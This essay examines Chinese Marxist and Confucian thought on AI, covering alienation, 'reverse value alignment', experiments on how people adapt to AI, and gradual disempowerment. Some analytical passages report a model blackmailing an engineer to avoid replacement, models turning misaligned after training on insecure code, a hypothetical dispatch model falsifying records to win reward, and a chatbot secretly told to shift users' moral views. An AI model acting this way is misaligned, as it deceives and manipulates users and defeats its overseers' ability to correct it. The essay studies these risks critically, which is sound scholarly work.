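Feng Xiang, a law professor at Tsinghua University, fears that machines will learn self-interest from capitalism. In a 2019 Shanghai lecture, *人工智能让我们害怕什么？*, he said that machines had so far obeyed people, but that people have conflicting interests and so train machines to have different values. He described self-interest as the first principle of capitalist society. A machine that learned this principle, he argued, would pursue its own interests as a "rational robot", and this would be the beginning of humanity's destruction.

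That would be large-scale alienation, with people's own way of life turned against them. But the argument has a gap, because companies train machines to serve the company or the customer, and a trading program that maximises its owner's profit has not learned to look after itself. Feng would need to add that models learn selfishness from human writing, or that staying in operation helps with almost any task. The second claim would apply equally to a socialist planning computer, in which case ending capitalism would not remove the danger.

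Feng also worries in the lecture that the power to make rules is passing from legislatures, which must respond to the public, to companies that profit from the rules. Feng gives the example of a railing along the middle of a road, a "hard rule" that stops drivers from crossing whether or not they know it or agree with it. Companies build similar rules into phones and apps, which people can use only if they tap "agree".

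Liu Yongmou, a philosopher of technology at Renmin University, argues that "humanity's biggest problem is the machinization of humans, not the humanization of machines" (quoted in Bertrand 2026, *What's left for us after AI?*). Marx made a similar point in 1844, when he wrote that industry throws some workers back into barbarous labour and turns others into machines. A call-centre worker who must read every sentence from a script is a familiar example.

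Bertrand finds an older parallel in the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi*. A gardener who carries water from a well jar by jar refuses a labour-saving device because he believes people who use machines develop a "machine-heart" that schemes and calculates. Marx would have accepted the device and been concerned with who owned the well. People can therefore become machine-like without being alienated in Marx's sense, for instance by picking up a habit of calculation that serves nobody else. Sun and Wang describe a related change, in which people adopt the values of AI systems.

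Liu's thesis also ranks dangers, and the ranking is hard to defend if an AI system that escaped control could kill many people. The thesis is more plausible as a claim about harm that is already common. Liu's essay *Technological Ethics*, which appeared in Arabic translation, calls for a "theory of choice" in the control of technology, so Liu does not seem to think machinisation is inevitable.

### A delivery rider

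An app directs the work of meal-delivery riders in Chinese cities. It assigns orders, suggests routes and counts down the minutes, and a late delivery costs the rider money. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation, "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System", which reported that the maximum time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018.

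When a rider delivers a meal, he also produces a record of how long the trip took. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the magazine that riders hurry to avoid penalties, which gives the system data on shorter trips. The algorithm learns from this data and shortens the time allowed again. This is very close to Marx's first aspect of alienation, in which the product of the work strengthens the power over the worker.

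The second aspect concerns the work itself. Unlike a mill hand in Marx's day, the rider can log off whenever he likes. But he still needs the money, and while logged on he decides very little about the order or pace of his work.

The delivery rider is also alienated from his species-being, which for Marx includes the human capacity to plan one's own work. A good rider learns which lifts are slow and which guards will let him through. If he worked freely, he would use this knowledge to make his own plan. Instead, the system gathers it from his location and delivery times, then sends him the plan as an instruction.

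The fourth aspect is alienation from other people. Riders deal with one another as competitors for orders, and with customers as people who give ratings. Hu Daping and Wang Xiaochun (2026), in *社会生产的自动化及其后果*, argue that technically produced images of society have become a power above the relations between people. A rating is a small example. A customer whose soup arrives cold blames the rider, who blames the restaurant, and none of them sees the managers who set the penalty for lateness. Marx's question about the owner is easy to answer here because a company owns the system.

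In *AI时代的数智治理* (2026), Chen Yun of Fudan University reports a similar analysis of taxi apps by the French economist Cédric Durand, who compares drivers for platforms such as Uber to medieval serfs. Drivers can leave for another platform, but it will work in much the same way, so switching is like moving from one lord's land to another's.

Much of this is older than AI. Human dispatchers also hurried couriers, and Marx found all four aspects of alienation in factories that had no algorithms. The algorithm makes a rider's effort affect his next deadline much more directly. Journalists, managers and officials were able to change the system's rules, though riders mostly were not. After the article appeared, the two main platforms announced that they would allow riders more time, and in July 2021 regulators told platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" to assess riders.

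### The dispute of 1983–84

Chinese Marxists have debated before whether people can suffer alienation in a country that has abolished capitalism. Wang Ruoshui, a deputy editor-in-chief of the *People's Daily*, argued from 1980 onward that they can. His examples came from thought, politics and the economy. People had made Mao Zedong into a god and then bowed to him. Officials who were supposed to be the people's servants had become their masters. The state had pursued industrial growth so blindly that it harmed the people it was meant to benefit.

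In March 1983 Zhou Yang took up the argument in a speech at the Central Party School for the centenary of Marx's death. Wang had helped draft the speech. Zhou had managed cultural policy for the Party, often harshly, until the Cultural Revolution, when he went to prison. He said that alienation existed under socialism in the same three areas, but that a socialist society could overcome it through reform. The *People's Daily* printed the speech.

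Hu Qiaomu, a member of the Politburo and one of the Party's leading theorists, objected. In October Deng Xiaoping attacked talk of socialist alienation in the speech that began a campaign against "spiritual pollution". Zhou criticised himself in public and Wang lost his post. In January 1984 Hu gave a long reply, also at the Party School. He accepted humanism as an ethical principle but rejected it as an explanation of history. He said the mature Marx had used alienation to describe the antagonisms of capitalism. Hu argued that socialist societies also had abuses, but that socialism did not cause them and calling them alienation implied that it did.

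Hu reasonably worried about using one word for both the cult of Mao and a badly planned factory. But the definition does not mention capital, and Wang's political example fits it well, since people set up an office, lose control of it and have to obey it.

### Capital, platforms and the state

Much recent writing on AI stays within the limit that Hu set. Liu Haijun (2021), in *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论*, holds that only socialist public ownership can end the paradoxes of AI, such as machines that save labour but leave workers unemployed. Yuan says that whether AI serves or endangers society depends on the mode of production. Wen Xu writes about "AI capitalism", and every model he names is American. He ends by claiming that China is creating a digital civilisation that puts the people before capital. Wang Yaqi likewise concludes that Chinese institutions are opening a path beyond alienation. Wang Xingfu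 (2025), in *AI时代的技术突破与风险反思*, contrasts long American dominance with the Chinese company DeepSeek's free, open release of models.

These authors may blame capitalism for alienation because they believe it is the cause, as Marxists elsewhere do, rather than because they are still obeying a speech from 1984. Chen Yun also applies the word to China. Her main examples are Western platforms, but she adds that Chinese online shops have replaced much of their customer-service staff with AI since 2024. She also lists power, along with religion and technology, among the things that can chain people.

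Even the Party's leading journal, *Qiushi*, has used the term "alienation" without confining it to capitalism. In July 2026 it published *让技术永远成为人的工具*, a commentary under the pen name Wen Ping, which says that machines should not be "alienated into a force that dominates humans". It asks whether human labour will become an appendage of data annotation, the labelling of examples used to train AI systems. It traces the overestimation of algorithms to Western "instrumental rationalism", but says the law should hold companies, platforms and developers responsible. These must include Chinese ones, since the proposed remedy is Chinese law.

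The same commentary warns of AI that decides who gets information, resources and opportunities while the public can neither understand nor question it. This warning could apply to a government system as well as a shopping app, but the commentary mentions the state only as the maker of rules. Feng Xiang, who discusses state surveillance more explicitly, admits that the cameras along the roads of Chinese cities may seem unsettling for privacy, but credits them with a large fall in violent crime and calls China the best at this kind of data collection. He also suggests that public ownership of data, with the government deeply involved in making rules, could make communism possible.

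Wang Ruoshui would have asked whether the people being filmed can direct the people who run the cameras. Feng's lecture, the *Qiushi* commentary, and the articles by Wen Xu and Wang Yaqi do not address this question. The old limit on the concept of alienation therefore no longer fully protects Chinese companies, but these four texts still do not apply the concept to the state.

### Is the concept too vague?

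In ordinary Chinese, *yihua* (alienation) can simply mean turning into something different, and authors use it loosely. Lu Jun (2025), in *“物物而不物於物”*, finds a warning about AI alienation in the *Zhuangzi*, which does not discuss capital or wage labour. Chen Yun defines alienation in the Marxist way in one place but calls it the opposite of individual freedom in another. Under the second definition, almost any influence on a person would count as alienation, including a parent's.

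The concept of alienation is often used vaguely, but the three conditions at the start of this section make it stricter. For any AI system, an investigator can ask whether the people under it helped to make it, whether they can change its rules, and whether they have to adjust to it. Members of a delivery cooperative who vote on their deadlines would not be alienated by this test, even if they worked hard and complained about it.

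### Does it presuppose a human essence?

The claim that people are alienated from their species-being requires an account of what that being is. Han Shuifa argues in *人工智能时代的人文主义* (2019) that AI and gene editing are changing human nature and that people will now consciously take part in their own evolution. If so, there may be no fixed human essence for people to be alienated from.

Marxists who appeal to the same idea of the human essence reach opposite conclusions about AI. Wang Yaqi quotes the philosopher Sun Weiping, who wrote in 2020 of a "new alienation" in which people become the appendages and slaves of a fast-moving intelligent system. Wang Shuixing (2022), in *人工智能与马克思人的本质的“新确证”*, replies that AI is a "new confirmation" of the human essence because it displays people's unlimited creative power.

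They can do so because they are referring to different people. Humanity as a whole has shown great powers by building AI, while a particular rider may be less able to use his own. A defender of the concept of alienation can also give up the idea of a human essence. Only the third of Marx's four aspects of alienation needs that idea, and a rider can notice that his hurry shortens his deadlines without a theory of human nature. The German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi has developed a theory of this sort, which defines alienation as a failure to make one's life and activities one's own, whatever they are. However, the concept then no longer provides an account of what people ought to become.

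### Would public ownership remove the harm?

Suppose a city took over the delivery platform and kept the software. The profits would go to the public, and the city might well relax the deadlines. But it would also have targets for speed and cost, and the riders' data would still train the system that directs them. In 1918 Lenin recommended that Soviet industry try out the Taylor system, the American method of timing and prescribing a worker's every movement, which remained the same method under its new owner.

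Marx's writing from 1844 gives this objection some support. He described private property as at first a result of alienated labour, and only later also a cause of it. He also criticised a "crude" communism in which the community becomes a general capitalist and everyone works for it.

Marxists can answer that Marx wanted the producers to control production together, and that state ownership was never his goal. This is a good reply, but it moves the question from who owns a system to who can change its rules. Wen Xu would then need to support his optimism about China with evidence that Chinese users and workers have a say in how models and platforms operate, and he gives none.

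### Alienation and the misaligned model

An engineer who tested only the dispatch model for misalignment might find nothing wrong. It predicts delivery times well, does what the company wants and stops when someone switches it off. To find the problem, one has to look at the riders, the data they produce and who sets the penalties, and the idea of alienation draws attention to these.

Suppose that the riders own the platform and vote on the deadlines, but the model has learned to record late deliveries as punctual because this earns a better score in training. Changing the ownership would not help, since the riders already own the platform. They need someone who can detect the false records and correct the training, and Marx's theory does not explain how to do either. It also gives no basis for predicting which models will have this fault.

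The two ideas overlap when people lose control altogether. Lan Yang quotes a passage in which Marx and Engels describe people's own product as "an objective power above us, eluding our control, thwarting our expectations". An AI model that its own laboratory could not stop would fit this description. Marxists would look for the cause in competition and property, and alignment researchers would look for it in the model's training, but the two explanations are compatible. Wang Yaqi, for example, blames capital for the harm AI does and also says it is urgent to turn value alignment into testable engineering standards.

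The schoolteacher with the obedient assistant is harder to place. Nothing commands him yet, although he has already begun to adjust to the machine.

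## Reverse value alignment: people adapting to machines

Sun and Wang use the term *reverse value alignment* (*nixiang jiazhi duiqi*) for the process in which people adjust their values to those of AI systems. They attribute this to the limits of human reason. As AI improves, people trust its decisions more than their own and start to use them to correct themselves. Sun and Wang think the process is still hard to see, but they expect irreversible damage if people ignore it until AI overtakes human intelligence.

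Reverse value alignment covers changes in people's values, not every effect of using AI. The teacher has aligned himself with the assistant if he starts to prize the qualities in his pupils that it describes well and to overlook the rest, but if he forgets how to plan a lesson, he has only lost a skill. The concept also seems to require that AI has values. Sun and Wang admit that nobody has established whether it does, but they hold that AI is never neutral, because its designers, data and algorithms all carry preferences. "The values of an AI system" can then mean the preferences that its output shows.

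### Three mistakes about alignment

Sun and Wang blame anthropocentrism first. They grant that it made sense with earlier technologies, but say it now leads people to think of alignment only as humans giving values to machines, so nobody looks for ways people are adapting to machines.

Sun and Wang draw here on a 2024 article by Wu Jing, whose title calls value embedding and value alignment an illusion of human *kongzhilun* (cybernetics, or control). Value embedding means building values into a technology at the design stage. They take from Wu the point that discussion of values stays at the border between humans and machines and never returns to the humans. People can't copy their values into a machine unless they know what those values are, and they disagree about them and change their minds, sometimes because of AI. When a company trains a new model on users' approval, it is measuring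 tastes that its previous model helped to form. Still, "illusion" is too strong for some of what companies do, because they can train a model to refuse to help make poisons, and check that it usually refuses, before anyone has settled what human values are.

Sun and Wang next reject the view that technology is neutral and that its moral character depends only on the user. They argue that an AI system is already full of its makers' values when the alignment work begins, and that adding more leads to "value overload". The criticism that they treat technology as neutral is unfair to alignment researchers, who train models further because the models have picked up unwanted things from their data. It better describes users who take a chatbot's answer as impartial.

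The last mistake is faith in technical control. Sun and Wang discuss two methods from Nick Bostrom for giving AI values. Engineers can write values into a system directly, but values differ from place to place and are hard to reduce to code. Engineers can also let the system infer values from human behaviour and feedback, as the makers of GPT-4 did, but Sun and Wang object that a machine trained on rewards only gets better at a goal it already has. They also see a contradiction in admitting that AI is a black box while believing that people fully control it.

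But people do control things they cannot explain. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University pointed out in the overseas edition of the *People's Daily* (2026) that the Wright brothers' aircraft flew long before anyone had the theory to explain it. Liang also said that designing safe aircraft required the theory, so the comparison also gives Sun and Wang some support.

### From deception to colonisation

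Reverse alignment has three stages in their account, starting with *value deception*. A model may learn in training to give the answers that testers want, and companies may advertise untested products as ethical. People accept the parts they can't see because they want the product and are used to relying on intuition.

The *surrender of sovereignty over values* comes next. People begin to consult AI on moral questions. To get good results quickly, they half-consciously imagine themselves as machines, think in the machine's patterns and borrow its language. Sun and Wang argue that because values are formed from thought and language, people's values may drift too. Wei Kai, who heads an AI institute at a state research academy, similarly worried in the *People's Daily* article that people are getting used to leaving judgement and choice to machines.

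The process ends in *reverse colonisation*, when society gives priority to whatever resembles the way AI works. People come to believe that everything can be calculated, and they neglect what they can't calculate. Sun and Wang describe this as "AI fetishism" and a form of alienation. People bring it about themselves in their hurry to master the technology, whether or not AI intends it.

The stages depend on one another less than this order suggests. The schoolteacher reached the second stage even though his assistant never deceived him. Faith in calculation is also older than AI, as the ranking of schools by exam results shows.

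Sun and Wang compare this process to Hegel's story of master and servant. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), two people fight for recognition until one, afraid of death, submits. The servant then works on things for the master to enjoy. But the master comes to depend on the servant, and he gets recognition from someone he does not respect. Meanwhile, the servant shapes the world through his work and discovers his own powers in it. Sun and Wang say that human values begin as the master, but AI's values end up in control while people remain master in name only.

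Hegel's account of the master fits well. The teacher who no longer plans his lessons depends on AI much as a lord who can't cook depends on his servant. The account of the servant is harder to apply, because Hegel's servant gains from his work only as a self-conscious being who has feared for his life. If AI is not a subject, the master declines without the servant gaining anything. Sun and Wang think that AI is at most a quasi-subject for now, so any gains at this stage would have to go to others, such as the companies that decide how the assistant answers.

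### When alignment succeeds

*Subjectivity Masking and Uncovering of Artificial Intelligence Value Alignment* (2025) is more positive about alignment. It argues that aligned AI protects people as subjects, keeps the human subject whole and clarifies the standing of human beings, but that alignment can also "mask" (*zhebi*) subjectivity in emotion, cognition and activity. Chinese translators use *zhebi* and its opposite, *jiebi* ("uncovering"), for Martin Heidegger's ideas of concealment and unconcealment. The paper recommends more emotional interaction, more transparent algorithms and more participation in practice.

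Masking could happen in several ways. A companion program that never hurts its users' feelings spares them the quarrels that teach people what others feel. An assistant that is nearly always right gives users little reason to check its answers, and one that does the whole job leaves them nothing to do. In all these cases, better alignment makes the problem worse. Sun and Wang mostly blame fake or lopsided alignment, so the idea of masking adds to their account.

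If AI only masks people's judgement, that judgement should return when they stop using the AI, but if they have taken on new values, the change should last. Researchers can test which has happened through experiments, at least over short periods.

### The evidence that Sun and Wang cite

Sun and Wang open with a coding experiment from Betley and colleagues' work on "emergent misalignment", and describe the result as an all-round "moral collapse". Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security holes and not tell the user. The best-known of these models, a version of GPT-4o, then gave misaligned answers to about a fifth of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, saying, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the training examples explained that the user wanted insecure code for a class. Sun and Wang are right that alignment can be fragile,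 but calling the result an all-round collapse overstates it, since the models often behaved normally. They also leave out that the code was harmful.

As evidence that AI now sees itself as humanity's equal, they cite a report that a model threatened an engineer to avoid being replaced. They attribute it to an Anthropic document of April 2025 called "Extreme Model Behavior Testing Framework". The reference looks mistaken, since the result matches one that Anthropic (2025) published in May of that year, in the system card for Claude Opus 4. According to Quartz, the testers made the model an assistant at a fictional company and let it read emails saying that it would soon go offline and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often tried to blackmail the engineer. Anthropic said that it had deliberately left the model few other options, and that such behaviour appeared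 "only in exceptional circumstances". The behaviour is alarming, but it does not show that the model considers itself humanity's equal.

Sun and Wang also cite DeepMind's 2018 paper on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shogi and go, as showing that AI strategy has gone beyond what human intuition can explain. The paper is about how well the program plays, and DeepMind did not test whether players could make sense of its moves.

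All three citations are about what machines do. Sun and Wang do not measure whether people adopt a machine's values, so the evidence for their main claim has to come from elsewhere.

### Working without the machine

Several experiments have tested how well people perform once they no longer have AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues, in which about 1,000 secondary-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with GPT-4 did 48 per cent better than the others during practice, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it.

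*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Sun and Wang borrow their definition of alignment from Brian Christian, who co-wrote the paper. In the first experiment, some participants could use GPT-5, which had been given the answers, for twelve fraction problems. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

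Those figures probably exaggerate the effect. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying. A second experiment used an unaided pretest instead, and the gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Most of the harm was among the 61 per cent of AI users who said they mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while people who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, almost as many as the control group. However, participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may already have been more persistent.

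Getting worse at fractions is a loss of skill, not a change of values. Giving up is a little closer to what Chinese authors mean by weakened subjectivity, since a subject has to stick to a purpose when the work gets dull, but the study's evidence on giving up is weaker. Because the final problems came straight after the practice, the experiment can't show whether people recover the next day.

Liu and colleagues describe the problem as a misalignment between short-term and long-term goals. They point out that a good mentor sometimes refuses to help, but AI assistants hardly ever do. This is the broad reading of value alignment, under which the teacher's assistant was at fault from the start.

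### Do people start to write and think alike?

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a language model. Essays by heavy users were neutral nearly 70 per cent more often. But people chose how much to use the model, and twelve refused to let it write any of the essay. People with no firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write for them.

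The same researchers have better evidence from 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised the essay after comments from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to three AI models and compared their revisions with the students'. The students made small changes in various directions, while the models made large changes in the same direction, even when asked only to correct the grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons. A model asked to correct the grammar wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

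This shows that AI changes the content of texts, though the people who put their names to them may believe what they believed before. But institutions act on texts. Abdulhai and colleagues report that AI wrote or heavily edited 21 per cent of the peer reviews for a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. The AI reviews gave scores a point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and significance than human reviews did. This is perhaps the nearest thing yet to reverse colonisation, because a profession's standards can shift without any reviewer changing their mind.

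Convergence also depends on what people are trying to achieve. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two preregistered trials, with 200 and 400 people, in which participants wrote short stories or camera advertisements with or without AI. Some were promised a bonus for quality and others a bonus for originality. Among people using AI, those writing for originality produced more varied texts than those writing for quality, though the difference was clear only in the larger trial. The people writing for originality kept using the AI but copied less of its text. Their texts were still less varied than those of people working alone. People with more experience of AI relied on its suggestions more, so experience alone doesn't seem to prevent convergence.

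### Shifting values in conversation

Two experiments measured values or moral judgements directly. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) gave 200 American adults real dilemmas submitted by other people, such as whether to take a better job in a city where one's partner does not want to live. Participants advised the person and filled in a standard values questionnaire in each of three rounds, held before, during and after exposure to AI. In the second round, most of them discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had told the models to help people think without recommending anything. The rest read a fixed text made from the same models' output.

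People who chatted moved towards personal concerns, especially achievement and power, and away from social ones. The shift was about a third to a half of a standard deviation and had almost vanished by the next dilemma. People's values did not become more alike, because they moved in the same direction from different starting points. This looks more like masking than lasting alignment with a machine. The experiment had no human conversation partners, so talking a problem over with anyone might have a similar effect.

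*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested deliberate persuasion on 53 young people in Hong Kong. Participants rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided morality. If someone had judged an act harshly, the persuasive chatbot argued for leniency, and vice versa. Among those who experienced both directions and returned two weeks later, initially lenient ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 straight after the conversation and 4.7 at the follow-up. Initially harsh ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. Ratings of the acts discussed in the neutral conversations hardly changed.

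The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, so it may not have caused the change. The neutral cases can't rule this out because they started near the middle, although Teng and colleagues report that further analyses did. They also conclude that participants did not notice the influence, because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since people can like someone they know is trying to persuade them.

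If the result holds, the lasting change came from a chatbot instructed to produce it, while the undirected chats that Rahman and colleagues studied had almost no lasting effect. Sun and Wang's thesis requires a lasting effect from ordinary use. But their thesis is about years of habit, and neither experiment followed anyone for longer than sixteen days, so small daily shifts could still add up.

### Gradual disempowerment

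The closest idea in English is *gradual disempowerment*, from the 2025 paper of that name by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, which offers an alternative to stories of a sudden AI takeover. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people because people vote and choose what to buy, and also because these systems need people to work, think and take part. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and labour has reason to keep them reasonably content. As AI replaces human work and thought, that reason weakens, and so does the force of votes and purchases. Losses of influence in one area then cause losses in others, for example when companies use economic power to influence politics. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, even if no AI system seizes power.

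Disempowerment and reverse alignment are different losses. Suppose people's values stay the same, but companies no longer need workers and the state can run on taxes from automated firms. People can still protest, but nobody has to listen. This is disempowerment without reverse alignment. If people instead keep their jobs and votes, but nearly all of them ask the same assistant what to want from an election, they still have power but have lost some of their own judgement about how to use it.

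Kulveit and colleagues better explain why institutions might stop serving people, because they identify what has made institutions serve people so far, while Sun and Wang say more about why people might not object. Both accounts cover culture. Kulveit and colleagues argue that ideas have so far needed human minds to spread, which limits how harmful to humans a successful idea can be, and that AI that makes and passes on culture would weaken this limit.

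Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. People in them watch society slide towards catastrophe and hardly resist. Jedlička expects movements and counter-movements, different paths in different countries, and "reactance", people's tendency to push back when they feel their freedom is under threat. The objection applies even more to Sun and Wang, whose three stages contain no resistance. The twelve participants who would not let a model write their essay are a small example of such resistance. But people can resist only an influence they notice, and a slow change in their own values is probably harder to notice than losing a job.

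### Is a change of values always a loss?

Sun and Wang treat reverse alignment as a danger, but they end by hoping that AI will make people face the relativity of values and bring about a new "enlightenment". Their definition does not allow for that hope, because it does not distinguish between learning from a machine and submitting to one. Go players now routinely invade the corner early in a game, a move that many teachers called a mistake until AI programs played it. These players have adjusted their standards to a machine's and play better as a result. Teng and colleagues mention an earlier study in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and few people would call that change a loss either.

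A change in moral values is harder to judge because there is no score to measure it by. The contraceptive pill helped to change what many people thought about sex and marriage. Whether someone sees that change as decline or progress depends on whether they hold the older or the newer values. If reverse alignment only means that values have changed, calling it a harm assumes that the old values were right.

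A defender of subjectivity can avoid this by asking how the change came about. People who change their minds as subjects can see what is influencing them, weigh the reasons, and go back if the reasons turn out to be bad. The go players could do all of this because they tried the new moves in their own games. The participants in Hong Kong could not, because they did not know the chatbot's instructions, and it would have argued for the opposite view if they had started on the other side.

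By this standard, the schoolteacher's case is worse than it looks. He can reject any answer the assistant gives him, but without a view of his own he has little to compare it with.

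## The Confucian person and AI in human relationships

The schoolteacher asked his AI assistant whether his brother had been right in their argument the night before. Marxists and defenders of subjectivity would ask how the habit of consulting an assistant affects his judgement. A Confucian would also consider the brother, because the two now have one less quarrel to settle between themselves. Confucians hold that people become good by going through quarrels, meals, illnesses and funerals with particular other people.

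### How someone becomes a person

The followers of Confucius (551–479 BCE) collected his sayings in the *Analects*. He prized *ren*, or humaneness, above all other virtues. He told one pupil that it meant loving people, and another that it meant mastering oneself and returning to *li*, the rites and norms of conduct. The character for *ren* combines the signs for "person" and "two", and Di Toro explains that Confucians think people develop their humanity only in relation to others. The family comes first among these relationships, and a disciple in the *Analects* calls respect for parents and elder brothers the root of *ren*.

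The rites (*li*) include sacrifices and weddings, but also how to greet a guest or answer an old man who has just repeated himself. They give people's feelings a form that others can recognise. They also train those feelings, since a child who has to serve his grandmother before himself will eventually notice what she likes to eat.

Confucius's two great successors disagreed about the natural tendencies that this training works on. Mencius, in the fourth century BCE, argued that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, before any thought of reward. He called such feelings the "sprouts" of virtue, which a good upbringing helps to grow. Xunzi, in the following century, thought that people's natural tendencies were bad and compared education to steaming and pressing warped wood until it is straight. Both believed that anyone could become a sage, and that it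 took a lifetime of self-cultivation (*xiushen*). Confucius said he had set his heart on learning at fifteen but could not do as he liked without going wrong until he was seventy.

Most of this effort takes place in roles. Mencius lists five relationships: parent and child, ruler and minister, husband and wife, older and younger, and friend and friend. Most are unequal, but both sides have duties. A father must raise and teach his son, and the son must respect him. Love is also graded. Mencius says the noble person is affectionate to family, humane to people in general, and careful with things. He was answering the Mohists, a rival school that urged equal concern for everyone. He thought concern for strangers grows out of love for one's parents and would fade without it.

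A person in this sense is something one becomes. Rošker (2023), in *Humanism, Post-Humanism and Transhumanism in Transcultural Perspective*, summarises the philosopher Xiang Shuchen's argument that Confucians see humanity as the result of taking part in a shared culture, so the line between human and non-human is fluid. This idea is risky if "person" also means someone with a right not to be harmed, because a neglected child would then have a weaker claim to that right than a scholar. The Confucian concept works better as an ideal of what people can become than as a test of who has that right.

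### Not a tool

In the *Analects* (2.12), Confucius says that the *junzi*, the morally noble person, is not a *qi*. A *qi* is a vessel or utensil with one use, such as a wine cup. Commentators have traditionally taken the line to mean that a noble person is more than a specialist. Di Toro, who borrows the line for a title, adds that nobody can use such a person as a tool, and that a noble person never acts apart from morality.

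One language model can do many kinds of work, so breadth of ability no longer separates people from machines very well. But the model works largely for purposes that others choose, and on Di Toro's reading this still makes it a tool.

The line is also a warning to human beings. Immanuel Kant taught that nobody may treat any person merely as a means, however bad that person is. Confucius was describing an achievement, and people can fall short of it by their own doing. A manager who becomes superb at meeting targets and never asks what the targets are for has turned himself into a utensil. (Confucius once told a gifted pupil, Zigong, that he was a vessel, though a precious one that belonged in a temple.)

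### A daughter, a father and a robot

Suppose a woman works in Shenzhen while her widowed father lives in a village in Hunan. After he has a stroke, she pays for a robot that lifts and washes him, reminds him to take his pills, and chats with him in the evenings. Both are pleased with it.

A liberal would ask whether the father and daughter chose this arrangement freely and whether anyone misled them. On the liberal view, people are complete individuals before they enter relationships, and may leave most of them. A Marxist would ask who owns the robot, and whether it gives the daughter time for activities of her own or only for more overtime. A Confucian would ask how the arrangement affects her as a daughter and him as a father.

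The Marxist subject is also social, but Marx was mainly concerned with relations like the one between worker and employer, where one worker can replace another. The daughter can't replace her father with another old man who needs care. She was also his daughter before she had made or chosen anything.

The Confucian person is more than her role. Confucius told children to remonstrate gently with parents who do wrong, which requires them to judge for themselves. *What Confucian Ethics Can Teach Us About Designing Caregiving Robots* (Elder, 2023) warns against dividing the world into a relational East and an individualist West, since both have more complicated ideas of the self.

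In *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction* (2026), the political theorist Daniel Bell tries to combine the two Chinese traditions. He uses "Confucian Communism" for China's mainstream political culture, which is officially Marxist but increasingly borrows its values from Confucius. Both traditions want to free people from material need. Marxists hope people will then do creative work, while Confucians hope for humane and harmonious relationships. In Bell's example of a self-driving car, the communist passenger paints while the Confucian has an intimate talk with a relative. The example is a little too easy, because the two ideals conflict when time is short. If the robot gives the daughter one free weekend a month, she can write songs in Shenzhen or take the train to Hunan, and Bell does not say which she should prefer.

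### When everyone is satisfied

The Confucian argument against replacing relationships with machines is that people are not born humane and have to practise with others who can be hurt, who have claims on them and who answer back. If a machine takes over one side of a relationship, the person on the other side loses that practice. People can therefore become less humane even if the machine works perfectly and everybody likes it.

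People may like using AI in their relationships even if it weakens their feelings for others, as a story in the *Analects* (17.21) helps explain. Confucius's pupil Zai Wo thought that three years of mourning for a parent was too long and that one was enough. Confucius asked if he would feel at ease eating fine rice and wearing brocade after a year, and Zai Wo said he would. "Then do it," Confucius replied, but after Zai Wo left, he called him lacking in *ren*. Zai Wo's ease was a sign of that lack. Someone whose feelings for a parent have weakened will not miss them, so a user satisfaction survey could not detect the loss.

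The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong gave the argument a modern form in *Rituals and Machines* (2019). Wong drew on Shannon Vallor's idea of moral deskilling, in which people lose moral skills for lack of practice, much as pilots who rely on the autopilot can lose skill at flying by hand. Confucians rely heavily on roles and rituals to form character, so Wong asked what happens to moral cultivation when people replace human company with machines.

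Gan Chunsong, a scholar of Confucianism whose 2019 essay Di Toro discusses, applies similar reasoning to learning. Gan thinks that pupils learn from the joys and frustrations of study and from their relationship with a teacher, and that education loses its social function if AI takes over. Bell would accept an AI teacher only where no human one is available, because a human teacher sets an example and eats, drinks and sings with the students after class.

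Bella Pei Wang (2026), in *A Confucian Critique of AI (Perpetual) Friendship*, argues that a chatbot that promises its users they will never be alone takes away the solitude that real friendship needs. Early Confucian texts tell the noble person to be watchful when alone, because only then can people find out whether they are sincere or merely performing for others. In Wang's account, friendship joins two people who have each examined themselves in this way. Wang distinguishes this solitude from loneliness, but the criticism of chatbots depends on which of the two a user has. A student who is always on the phone may need more time alone, but a widower who hasn't spoken to anyone for days does not.

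The argument has two weak points. First, the claim that people get less practice when a machine does a task is about behaviour, and the classics can't establish it. A daughter who no longer has to lift her father might visit less often, or more often and in a better temper. Second, AI might also give people practice. According to Di Toro, the philosopher Liu Jeeloo has proposed a Confucian code for robots whose seventh rule requires them to help people who are trying to improve morally. A chatbot that told the schoolteacher to ring his brother would be following that rule.

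### Looking after a parent

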